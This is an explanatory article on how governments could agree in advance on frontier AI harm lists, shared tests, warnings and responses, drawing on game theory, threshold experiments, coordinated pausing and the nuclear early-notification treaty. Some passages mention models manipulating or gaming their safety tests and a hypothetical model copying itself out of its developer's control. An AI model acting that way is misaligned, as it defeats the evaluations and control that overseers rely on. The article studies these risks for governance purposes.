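# International coordination on frontier AI risk: agreeing harms and detection methods in advance

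## What governments would have to agree before a crisis

International coordination on frontier AI risk is governments' joint effort to manage the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Those dangers include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop. So far the effort has mostly produced declarations, voluntary pledges by companies and joint research. A narrower idea is advance agreement, in which several governments decide before a crisis which harms matter, how to detect them, whom to warn and how to respond. This is meant to address the problem that each regulator's powers stop at a border, while a company can release a model in dozens of countries at once and developers elsewhere may copy or match it within months.

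Suppose a government laboratory in country A tests a model that a company in country B already sells in forty countries. The laboratory gives the model to one group of volunteers with no training in biology, gives another group only a search engine, and asks both to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, with harmless stand-ins for the sensitive details. The volunteers with the model do far better. Nobody has been harmed, and the finding could be wrong, since the groups were small and a plan on paper is far from a weapon. Still, the case is similar to real events. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons.

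Governments would have to agree in advance who decides that such a finding is serious, who is told about it, and who can act. Country A has the evidence but no power over the company. Country B has that power, but its officials did not run the test and may suspect A of trying to hold back a competitor. The other countries have users, possibly including attackers, but have not been told about the finding.

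### The four parts of an advance agreement

An advance agreement would answer those questions with a list of harms, a method for detecting them, a warning and a response, each of little use without the others.

Without an agreed harm list, meaning a list of the outcomes or capabilities that governments regard as seriously concerning, two countries could accept every detail of a test and still disagree about whether the result requires action. Country A's scientists might see an emergency, while country B's officials might think the model only repeats what is in any university library. Other governments would then treat A's warning as one government's opinion.

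If governments agree on a list of harms but not on how to detect them, they can still argue over which test to use, with each side picking the one that suits it. B's scientists, for example, give the model a multiple-choice virology exam, find nothing unusual and declare it safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a demanding standard: a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

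A and B could agree on both the harm and the test but leave open whom to warn. A's laboratory would have a good reason to keep its finding quiet, because publication would tell attackers which model to buy. Only the two governments and the company would then know, and police and health authorities elsewhere would carry on as before. Governments may also never learn what a company knows about its own systems. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) from the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments cannot coordinate against threats they cannot see. An incident channel, a standing line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, would therefore have to carry confidential findings as well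 as public alarms.

Governments can recognise a harm and still have no agreed response, as happened with Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI. In December 2025 its users began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, some of them children. Everybody could see the harm and hardly anybody disputed it. According to an article in Just Security, *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, Malaysia and Indonesia banned the system, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the offices of X, the social network that carries Grok. The company then blocked such images where they were illegal, but users in some other places could still produce them.

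The response is also where experts have the least to offer. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on an expert meeting at the 2025 Paris summit and ends with a list of open questions, including what to do once a model crosses a threshold. Governments could borrow from existing emergency systems. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a four-stage system that China uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies, and that a Chinese standards committee, TC260, has adopted for AI. The paper proposes adding dangerous-capability tests, thresholds and pre-planned safeguards to the first two stages. Leading Western companies already use these tools, which makes a common procedure a little easier to imagine.

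### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) compared frontier AI with "today's most advanced models". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that a later official definition dropped the word "today's", so that the frontier moves as models improve. An agreement that covers only frontier models may therefore stop covering a model within months, even though the model is still just as useful to an attacker. Some governments use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a more stable marker. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Koessler and colleagues regard compute as only a first filter, since it is easy to measure but a poor indicator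 of danger.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The experiment in country A is an uplift study, which compares how people perform with the model and how they perform with ordinary tools.

A red line is a use, behaviour or capability that the parties agree must not occur, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards or other action become necessary. It is more permissive than a red line because a developer may cross it if the safeguards follow. Bengio and colleagues give a typical company rule, under which the developer tightens security, controls deployment and monitors use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

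A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, expressed as probability and severity, above which a risk is unacceptable. An invented example shows how it differs from a capability threshold. Ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% a year. An AI model raises a group's chance fivefold, but its safeguards deny that help to nine groups in ten. Governments have set a capability threshold ("significant help to untrained people") and a risk threshold ("a rise of no more than 0.1 percentage points a year").

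| Situation | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Rise caused by the model | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10% | none | not applicable | not applicable |
| Model with working safeguards | 0.14% | 0.04 points | crossed | not crossed |
| Same model without safeguards | 0.50% | 0.40 points | crossed | crossed |

Safeguards don't change a model's underlying ability, so they don't affect whether it crosses a capability threshold. A risk threshold measures what people care about, but applying it requires figures nobody has: how many groups are trying to cause harm, how likely each is to succeed, and how often the safeguards work.

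Older industries do have numerical risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The experts at the Paris meeting doubted that AI could follow soon, because the systems are new, general-purpose and still changing, though some replied that nuclear power was also young when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. Company practice supports the doubters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of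 billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to it.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. This would also suit governments, because two national laboratories can repeat each other's capability tests. A dispute over how many terrorists are attempting attacks would be harder to settle, because it would involve secret intelligence on both sides.

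A trigger is a finding or event that starts a warning or response under a rule the parties wrote beforehand. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a study on the forum LessWrong, examines rules that require confirmed harm before anyone escalates an incident. When thieves copy a model's parameters or a credible weapons threat appears, the developer is usually the first to notice but is unlikely to see the damage downstream. Under such a rule, a warning would typically come only after severe and irreversible harm, and Country A's experiment, which has no victims, would trigger neither a warning nor a response.

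An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its maker cannot recall it, and users who run it on their own machines can often remove the safeguards, so it is prudent to plan with the 0.50% figure in the table. If the model in the example were open-weight, an order to withdraw it from sale would achieve very little. Governments would have to use other defences, such as controls on the laboratory materials an attacker needs.

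### Who would have to act

Developers run the first tests and can change or withdraw a model they host themselves. National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have technical staff and testing agreements with companies, and many of them cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes formal duties in a crisis, beyond advising and monitoring risks. Regulators can issue orders, but only within their own territory. Security agencies know more than anyone else about who might be trying to build a weapon, but are the least free to share what they know. International bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD can convene governments and propose common definitions, but most have no enforcement powers.

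In the United States, home to many of the largest developers, companies' cooperation with the government is largely voluntary. A commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), describes a presidential order of June 2026 that rejects compulsory licensing and directs agencies to design a scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. In October the White House and several leading companies made a joint commitment on frontier AI, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes as a path to self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. If country B were the United States, its officials might well have seen the model early, but only because the company chose to show it to them.

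### The summits and the Bletchley Declaration

Governments have had four summits at which to discuss this. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union backed a ministerial statement that included a promise to identify thresholds for severe risk, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Paris followed in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and by then the emphasis had shifted. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration, which is about sharing the benefits of AI, under seven headings that begin with human capital and wider access. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations signed it,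 but that it contained no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the total as 91 endorsers. TIME quoted the White House official Michael Kratsios as saying in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and reported that the Paris and New Delhi meetings were as much trade fairs as diplomatic events.

The Bletchley Declaration remains the broadest statement of shared concern about frontier AI in particular. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in 2024. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They also named problems of control. This is the beginning of a list of harms, but it doesn't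 specify levels of severity. On detection, the signatories promised suitable metrics and testing tools only as part of their "respective" national policies, and accepted that their approaches might differ. The text doesn't require governments to warn one another, and on response the signatories resolved to act "as appropriate".

At Bletchley, governments agreed on the risks more easily than on who should test for them. China endorsed the declaration on the first day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies that recognised the importance of working together on tests. China is not on the list.

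### What an advance agreement need not be

The agreement does not have to be a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues describe protocols that international organisations could activate without waiting for states to reach consensus, along with emergency lines between decision-makers and regular contact among technical experts. The Just Security article calls for national institutes to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border, and for notification agreements that need no new treaty body. The GCSP commentary favours about 72 hours, the period already set in New York's AI law.

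Under the Just Security proposal, each government would respond with whatever powers it has, above a minimum that all can meet, so their laws would not need to be identical. In the weapon case, country B might order the company to disable certain functions, another country might block sales, and a third might only alert its health ministry. All three could still rely on the same test and the same warning.

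The definition does not include a ban on development either. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that governments should negotiate when to slow or pause AI development, rather than its general speed. Her early signs include fast growth in AI systems' share of AI research and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. When such signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause. Wagman, who used to chair a risk group in the international anti-money-laundering body, thinks this can work without trust or shared values, provided that cheating is likely enough to be detected and the consequences are serious enough.

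Wilkinson and colleagues are much more pessimistic about binding commitments. They think the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis. They too want governments to draft agreements and red lines now, though they concede that the use of any draft will depend on the politics at the time. The disagreement is therefore largely about when governments will bind themselves. What governments are asked to promise also matters, because a warning about a model already on sale is much easier to verify than a pause in secret research. A suspicious government can buy access to the model and repeat the test.

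Several kinds of evidence are relevant to whether governments could manage this and whether it would help. Formal models and laboratory games isolate the incentives but are less realistic. Agreements on nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and the ozone layer are real examples, but they concern other dangers. Official texts and expert surveys show how far the lists of harms already overlap, and joint tests by national institutes show whether scientists in different countries find the same thing in the same model. Researchers have also tried reporting rules on sample incidents and measured how fast a capability spreads after release. The cross-border incidents of 2026 and the diplomatic record make it possible to compare what governments promised each other with what they did.

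## Why agreeing beforehand should help: models and laboratory games

The simplest argument for agreeing in advance comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A government may be willing to restrict a dangerous AI system if it can count on other governments to do the same, but afraid to act alone. It would then give up the system's benefits and hold back its own companies, while the danger still reached it from abroad. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

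### The assurance game

Suppose countries A and B can each restrict a dangerous system on their own territory or wait. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for each government.

| | B restricts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by restricting if it is certain that B will restrict (4 against 3), and by waiting if it is certain that B will wait (2 against 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both governments restrict and one in which both wait. Both governments prefer the first, but neither can bring it about alone.

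In practice A would be unsure whether B will restrict. If p is the probability that B restricts, restricting brings A 4p on average and waiting brings it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restricting is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3. A government that sees a 60% chance of its neighbour restricting will therefore wait. B makes the same calculation about A, so both may go on waiting even though each would prefer to restrict if the other did.

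An advance agreement is meant to raise p. It can work without changing what either government wants, but only if their preferences are roughly those in the table. If waiting alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because sole use of the system brought a large military advantage, A would do better by waiting whatever B did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, which confidence in the other side can't solve without penalties or rewards. A government that loses more from a joint restriction also needs more confidence in the other side. If the company is based in B, for example, and lost sales reduce the value of a joint restriction to 3.2 for B, B has to be 91% sure that A will act before acting itself.

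The payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured them for real governments. Much of the disagreement about AI diplomacy is about which game governments are playing. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, are in effect describing a prisoner's dilemma when they write that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits.

### Separate tests and a shared test

Governments also have to find out that a system is dangerous. Suppose that it is, and two countries each run their own test. Each test detects a real danger 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The tests err independently, and neither government sees the other's result.

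A's test raises an alarm, so A knows the danger is real. But there is only a 60% chance that B's test has also raised one, and B will not restrict a system that looks safe to it. Since 60% is below the 2/3 threshold, A does better by waiting, which would bring it 2.6 on average, than by restricting, which would bring it 2.4. B would reason the same way, so neither government acts, even in the 36% of cases in which both have found the danger.

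With a shared test, both governments see the same alarm, and each knows that the other has seen it. If they have agreed that both will restrict after an alarm, each can expect the other to act, and restricting gives a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for waiting. The test isn't enough without the agreement, because both governments could still wait, each expecting the other to wait.

The drawback of sharing one test is that everyone misses the same dangers. A shared test misses a danger 40% of the time, while two separate tests both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Governments can avoid most of this loss if they keep two different tests, share both results and restrict the system when either test raises an alarm. The averages for a system that is actually dangerous are as follows:

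| Arrangement | At least one test finds the danger | Both governments restrict | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, results kept private | 84% | never | 2.00 |
| One shared test | 60% | 60% | 3.20 |
| Two different tests, both results shared | 84% | 84% | 3.68 |

The best arrangement keeps its advantage only if the tests differ. Two laboratories that use the same questions and techniques for drawing out a model's abilities will tend to miss the same things. But this overlap also makes it easier to act on a private result. Once the share of dangers that both tests miss rises from 16% to 20%, an alarm in A implies a 2/3 chance of an alarm in B, and any further overlap makes it worthwhile for A to act on its own alarm. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) describes a similar choice for AI companies and their auditors. Several auditors would discover more kinds of failure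 than one standard set of tests, but would find it harder to agree on what counts as dangerous. National institutes have begun to run joint tests, which give some evidence of how much their errors overlap.

False alarms complicate the choice. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that each test misses 40% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Rule for restricting a model | Dangerous models caught (of 100) | Harmless models restricted (of 900) | Share of restrictions that are justified |
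|---|---|---|---|
| One shared test raises an alarm | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Either of two tests raises an alarm | 84 | 88 | 49% |
| Both of two tests raise an alarm | 36 | 2 | 94% |

The rule that catches the largest number of dangerous models also restricts the largest number of harmless ones. A private alarm becomes a still weaker guide to what the other government will do, since the chance that B's test agrees with A's falls from 60% to about 36%. Mistakes also add up over time. If B's officials have seen so many false alarms that they ignore one alarm in three, p falls to 2/3 and A no longer gains by acting on the others. It would therefore make sense for the governments to retest a model jointly after an alarm from either test, and to restrict it only if the retest confirms the result. Retesting takes time, which is a serious objection if the model is already on sale.

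Both governments also have to find the alarm convincing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, points out that a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon. It reports a suggestion to work backwards from a result that would persuade policymakers, such as one from a randomised trial with non-experts. Country A's experiment with volunteers is similar to such a trial, and B's officials would find it harder to dismiss if they had helped design it.

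### Why a message may not be enough

It may not be enough for A to tell B what it has found. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows why with a deliberately paradoxical example. In a version with the two governments, only A learns whether there is a danger. If there is one, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

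If B receives nothing, the most likely explanation is that there is no danger, so B waits. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the ordinary situation has a probability of 51%, while the chance that the other situation holds and the message is lost is 49% multiplied by the failure rate, or about half a per cent here.

Now suppose A has found a danger and sent its warning but received no confirmation. Perhaps the warning got lost and B is waiting, which happens 1% of the time. Or perhaps the warning arrived and the confirmation got lost, which happens 0.99% of the time (99% × 1%). A lost warning is slightly more likely, so A puts the chance that B will restrict at just under half. That is below 2/3, so A waits.

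B can work this out. If B has confirmed the warning but heard nothing more, it is slightly more likely than not that its confirmation was lost and that A is waiting. So B waits too. The same reasoning applies after every later message, and neither government ever restricts, even after a hundred confirmations. They lack common knowledge, in which everybody knows a fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

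Real officials would surely stop reasoning like this after two or three rounds, and two ministers who had exchanged ten confirmations would probably act. The result also depends on the payoffs. If each government needed only 40% confidence before restricting, the chain of reasoning would break at the unconfirmed warning. The example is more useful as a guide to how an incident channel should work than as a prediction of what officials would do. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can then coordinate if messages seldom fail. With the payoffs used here, each message would have to fail less than a third of the time, so that a government that received it could be more than 2/3 sure that the other had too. The private tests failed because they worked like a mediator whose messages go missing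 40% of the time.

*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more realistic timing and to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A chain of calls between pairs of governments is therefore a poor way to prepare joint action. A single notice sent to every government at once, or a meeting they all attend, would be better.

In global games, a family of models that economists have developed since the 1990s, each government has a private and slightly inaccurate reading of how serious a danger is. Every government would ignore a very mild danger and would act alone against a very severe one. In between, each restricts only if its reading is above a threshold. A government whose reading is exactly at the threshold thinks the other's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so it must be willing to restrict when the odds that the other will do so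 are even. In the worked example, even odds make restricting worth 2 on average and waiting worth 2.5. Neither government would restrict until the danger was bad enough to reduce the value of waiting together from 2 to 1.

Across that whole range, both governments have evidence of the danger and would gain by restricting together, but neither acts. More accurate private tests don't solve the problem, because a government close to the line in a global game can never tell which side of it the other is on. In the simpler example, by contrast, a test that caught 70% of dangers would have been good enough to act on. Each government can base its expectations of the others on a public result, but for the same reason a mistaken public result misleads them all at once.

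### Experiments with catastrophe thresholds

Economists have tested some of this reasoning in experiments with real people and small sums of money. The best known come from climate change research, but their design applies to any danger that a group can avoid only through enough joint effort.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and could buy up to ten at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15, which represented a climate catastrophe. An equal share was 15 chips and cost €6. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, and everyone knew that neither was binding.

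Ten groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, and eight of them avoided the catastrophe. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded.

When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, none of the twenty groups avoided the catastrophe, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. On average, the twenty groups bought fewer than 80 chips, about half as many as the groups that knew the threshold, even though they had proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more. Students said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

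The reason is that one more chip is worth less when the threshold is more uncertain. An expensive chip cost its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip in that range raises the chance of safety by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a student who stands to lose €15. In a range of 100 chips, it raises the chance by 1 percentage point, worth 15 cents. The gain equals the cost at a range of about 15.8 chips. The students are in a coordination game much like the assurance game when the range is narrower than that, and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

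Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges and ten groups per range.

| Where the threshold could lie | Result for the ten groups | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
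| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None avoided it, and one group reduced the risk by 7 percentage points | 18% |

Behaviour changed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicted. The results for the known threshold and for the widest range are identical to the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups rather than from a repeat of the experiment.

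Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to cooperation in the laboratory, which is encouraging for AI. Governments may not need to agree on whether an AI-assisted pandemic would kill thousands or millions before they act together to prevent one. But cooperation needed a very precise threshold, and nobody knows what level of capability would make an AI catastrophe possible, or how much restraint would prevent one. The uncertainty is arguably worse for AI than in the laboratory, where the students knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that players did especially badly when they did not know the probabilities either, though early signals of willingness to contribute helped. However, a short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some experiments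 find no significant difference between known and unknown probabilities.

Governments can agree on a capability threshold at which they will act. This would remove uncertainty about each other's behaviour, but not about where the real danger begins. The experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because crossing the threshold in the laboratory automatically cost every player €15, whereas a country that ignores an agreed AI threshold may suffer nothing unless the other parties impose a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries facing an uncertain threshold need some means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

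### How far students can stand for states

Students with €15 at stake are a poor substitute for governments. The players had equal resources, stayed anonymous, decided once and answered to nobody. States differ greatly in power, deal with each other for decades, and can watch and punish one another. Ministries, legislatures and company lobbying all shape their decisions. Some of these differences should make cooperation easier and others harder, so the percentages don't transfer to diplomacy.

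Later experiments show which results hold with different players and rules. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people at an Australian university played ten rounds in groups of six, so they could see whether others kept their word. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an uncertain one. Uncertainty still did harm, but much less than in the single-round game. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A vague warning did not help (38%), while a precise one seemed to (61%), although with ten groups per condition the improvement could have been chance.

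*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports an experiment with 750 adults recruited online, with an average age of about 40. When the threshold was low and known, all 25 groups reached it. When reaching it required three quarters of the players' money, only 64% of groups succeeded even though they knew exactly where it was, and 28% reached the same level when the threshold was uncertain. Late warnings that the threshold was nearer than players had thought did not significantly improve on this. Certainty therefore helps less when the necessary sacrifice is large. If the same is true of governments, a precise trigger for exchanging warnings would work better than an equally precise trigger for halting development.

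In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, policymakers at the Paris climate conference estimated future temperatures after seeing model projections in one of several formats. This experiment tested how actual negotiators interpret evidence, but not whether they would cooperate. The threshold games are best read as evidence about incentives. They show that precise knowledge of a threshold can make people keep promises they would otherwise break, but they provide little evidence of how often states would do so.

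### Disclosing planned responses

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha 2026) applies this research to AI. The leading companies' safety policies contain internal triggers for tighter safeguards, but they are mostly about preventing harm. If prevention fails, companies and governments would have to discuss a joint response for the first time during a crisis, or act without knowing how the others make decisions. Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments for the claim that cooperation collapses when either the location of a threshold or the consequences of crossing it are uncertain. The experiments support the claim about location, but uncertainty about the consequences had no significant effect.

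The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard format, listing the finding that would make them act, the actions they would take and the resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps or conflicts. It could keep sensitive plans confidential among the participants.

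In the assurance game, the registry gives each side a better estimate of p. The parties only have to say what they would do if certain evidence appeared, even if they disagree about how likely a disaster is. Mengesha considers a single global system unrealistic for now and would start with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries, or particular industries. The plans would need to be compatible but not identical.

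Disclosed plans can also coordinate developers on weaker safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a developer to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without such safeguards. The plan is clear and public, but if every developer adopted it, one careless company could release all the others from their commitments.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme is for AI developers and more demanding. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other developers are notified and pause their own similar work, including publishing related research. During the pause, the original developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold,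 which could be stricter than the one it failed.

The paper describes four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign a contract with one another, with financial penalties for breaking it.
- All developers hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells the others when one fails.
- The law requires tests and pauses, and a regulator enforces them.

Alaga and Schuett think the common auditor is the most promising version for the near future, and that legal requirements should eventually follow. The auditor plays the role of the shared test in the worked example, sending everyone the same result. Because developers don't have to discuss their plans directly, using an auditor may also reduce the risk of breaking competition law. But everyone then shares the auditor's blind spots, a problem Alaga and Schuett partly address by having the auditor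 take advice from outside researchers and update the tests.

The paper acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet supports the scheme's benefits and that its argument rests on plausibility. Some of its assumptions are also out of date. It argues that the worry about a pause helping China catch up is exaggerated, partly because Chinese companies then had less incentive to build frontier models. Chinese companies now make some of the world's strongest models, so a pause that leaves them out would be much harder to defend. The scheme also assumes that developers can withdraw access to similar models, which is impossible for open-weight ones. The paper therefore proposes that participants not release frontier models in that form.

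### Objections

A promise to restrict is easy to make and may be worthless. In the assurance game, a government that secretly intends to wait gets 3 if the other restricts and 2 if it doesn't, so it has reason to promise restraint and hope the other believes it. Honest and dishonest governments would therefore make the same promise. The laboratory evidence is more favourable. When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged, even though the pledges were not binding. People seem to keep promises when it is in their interest, which depends on the danger being clear.

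To address the problem of cheap talk, Mengesha proposes making plans specific, dated and comparable, and backing them with money, for instance a bond that is forfeited if its owner fails to act when the trigger occurs. In the worked example, a bond worth 1 unit would lower the confidence that a government needs from 2/3 to 1/3, and a bond worth more than 2 would make restricting the better choice whatever the other side did. This only works if everybody can see that the trigger has occurred, so it needs a shared test. It also needs somebody with the authority to collect the bond, which is easier to arrange for companies under one regulator than for sovereign states. Mengesha accepts that nothing guarantees compliance without enforcement, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. That is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that filing a plan means being able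 to carry it out, a danger Mengesha also acknowledges.

Another objection is that an exact threshold encourages developers to race to just below it. People in the experiments did aim for the threshold and little more. When they knew it was 150 chips, groups bought 151 on average. In Hurlstone and colleagues' ten-round game, $22 from each player would have guaranteed safety after the precise warning. Groups mostly aimed for $20, which left an even chance of disaster, and only a fifth reached the safe total. An AI developer could also train a dangerous model to pass the tests without making it safe. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions and methods secret and using long tests with human participants, which are harder to prepare for. Governments could also set the trigger well below the level they fear, but this margin would interrupt harmless models more often, so developers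 would press to shrink it.

Rigid triggers also cause problems, since a rule written today may start a costly pause over a harmless result and fail to cover a danger nobody foresaw. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, a case that current company policies don't clearly address. Competitors might also abuse a rigid rule. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its rivals, or that a lagging one could do so to catch up. They propose open test procedures and whistleblower protection.

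Regular revision would help with outdated rules. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for an annual meeting to review the treaty's training-compute threshold, and another for revising it as often as every couple of months. They also report that the proposed compute levels above which international rules would begin range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000.

The usual remedy for rigidity is to let officials use their judgement, but each exception they might make gives the other government less reason to expect action. An agreement could sensibly make the early, easy steps automatic, such as notifying the other governments and repeating the test together, and leave restrictions to a decision within a fixed time. A mistaken alarm would then lead to some laboratory work and a few awkward calls, and B would know that A had seen the same result before either had to choose.

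## What nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and the ozone layer show

Governments have already made some steps automatic for other dangers. A country that has a nuclear accident or a serious outbreak must legally notify others, though each state mostly decides its own response. The treaty that protects the ozone layer goes further and sets binding limits on harmful products. COVID-19 severely tested the disease rules and provides some evidence of how such an agreement works in an emergency.

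### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours, and no treaty obliged it to. Two days after the explosion, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only under Swedish pressure, played down its severity, and did not disclose its full extent until late August.

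Governments adopted a treaty on early notification on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. Only three states had to accept it for it to enter into force, which it did a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport of nuclear material and several uses of radioactive isotopes, whether a government or a private company runs them. If radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", the country must "forthwith" tell the states at risk and the International Atomic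 Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and where. It must promptly add whatever information it has on the cause, the likely course of the accident, the make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures, and keep this information up to date. Every party must keep a contact point open around the clock, and the IAEA passes notices on to other countries.

Much still depends on the judgement of the country that had the accident. The treaty does not define the radiation level at which a release becomes significant for other countries, and it requires notification "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours. Notification is optional for accidents involving anything not on the treaty's list of facilities, which leaves out nuclear weapons. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. The treaty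 has no inspections and no penalty for failing to notify.

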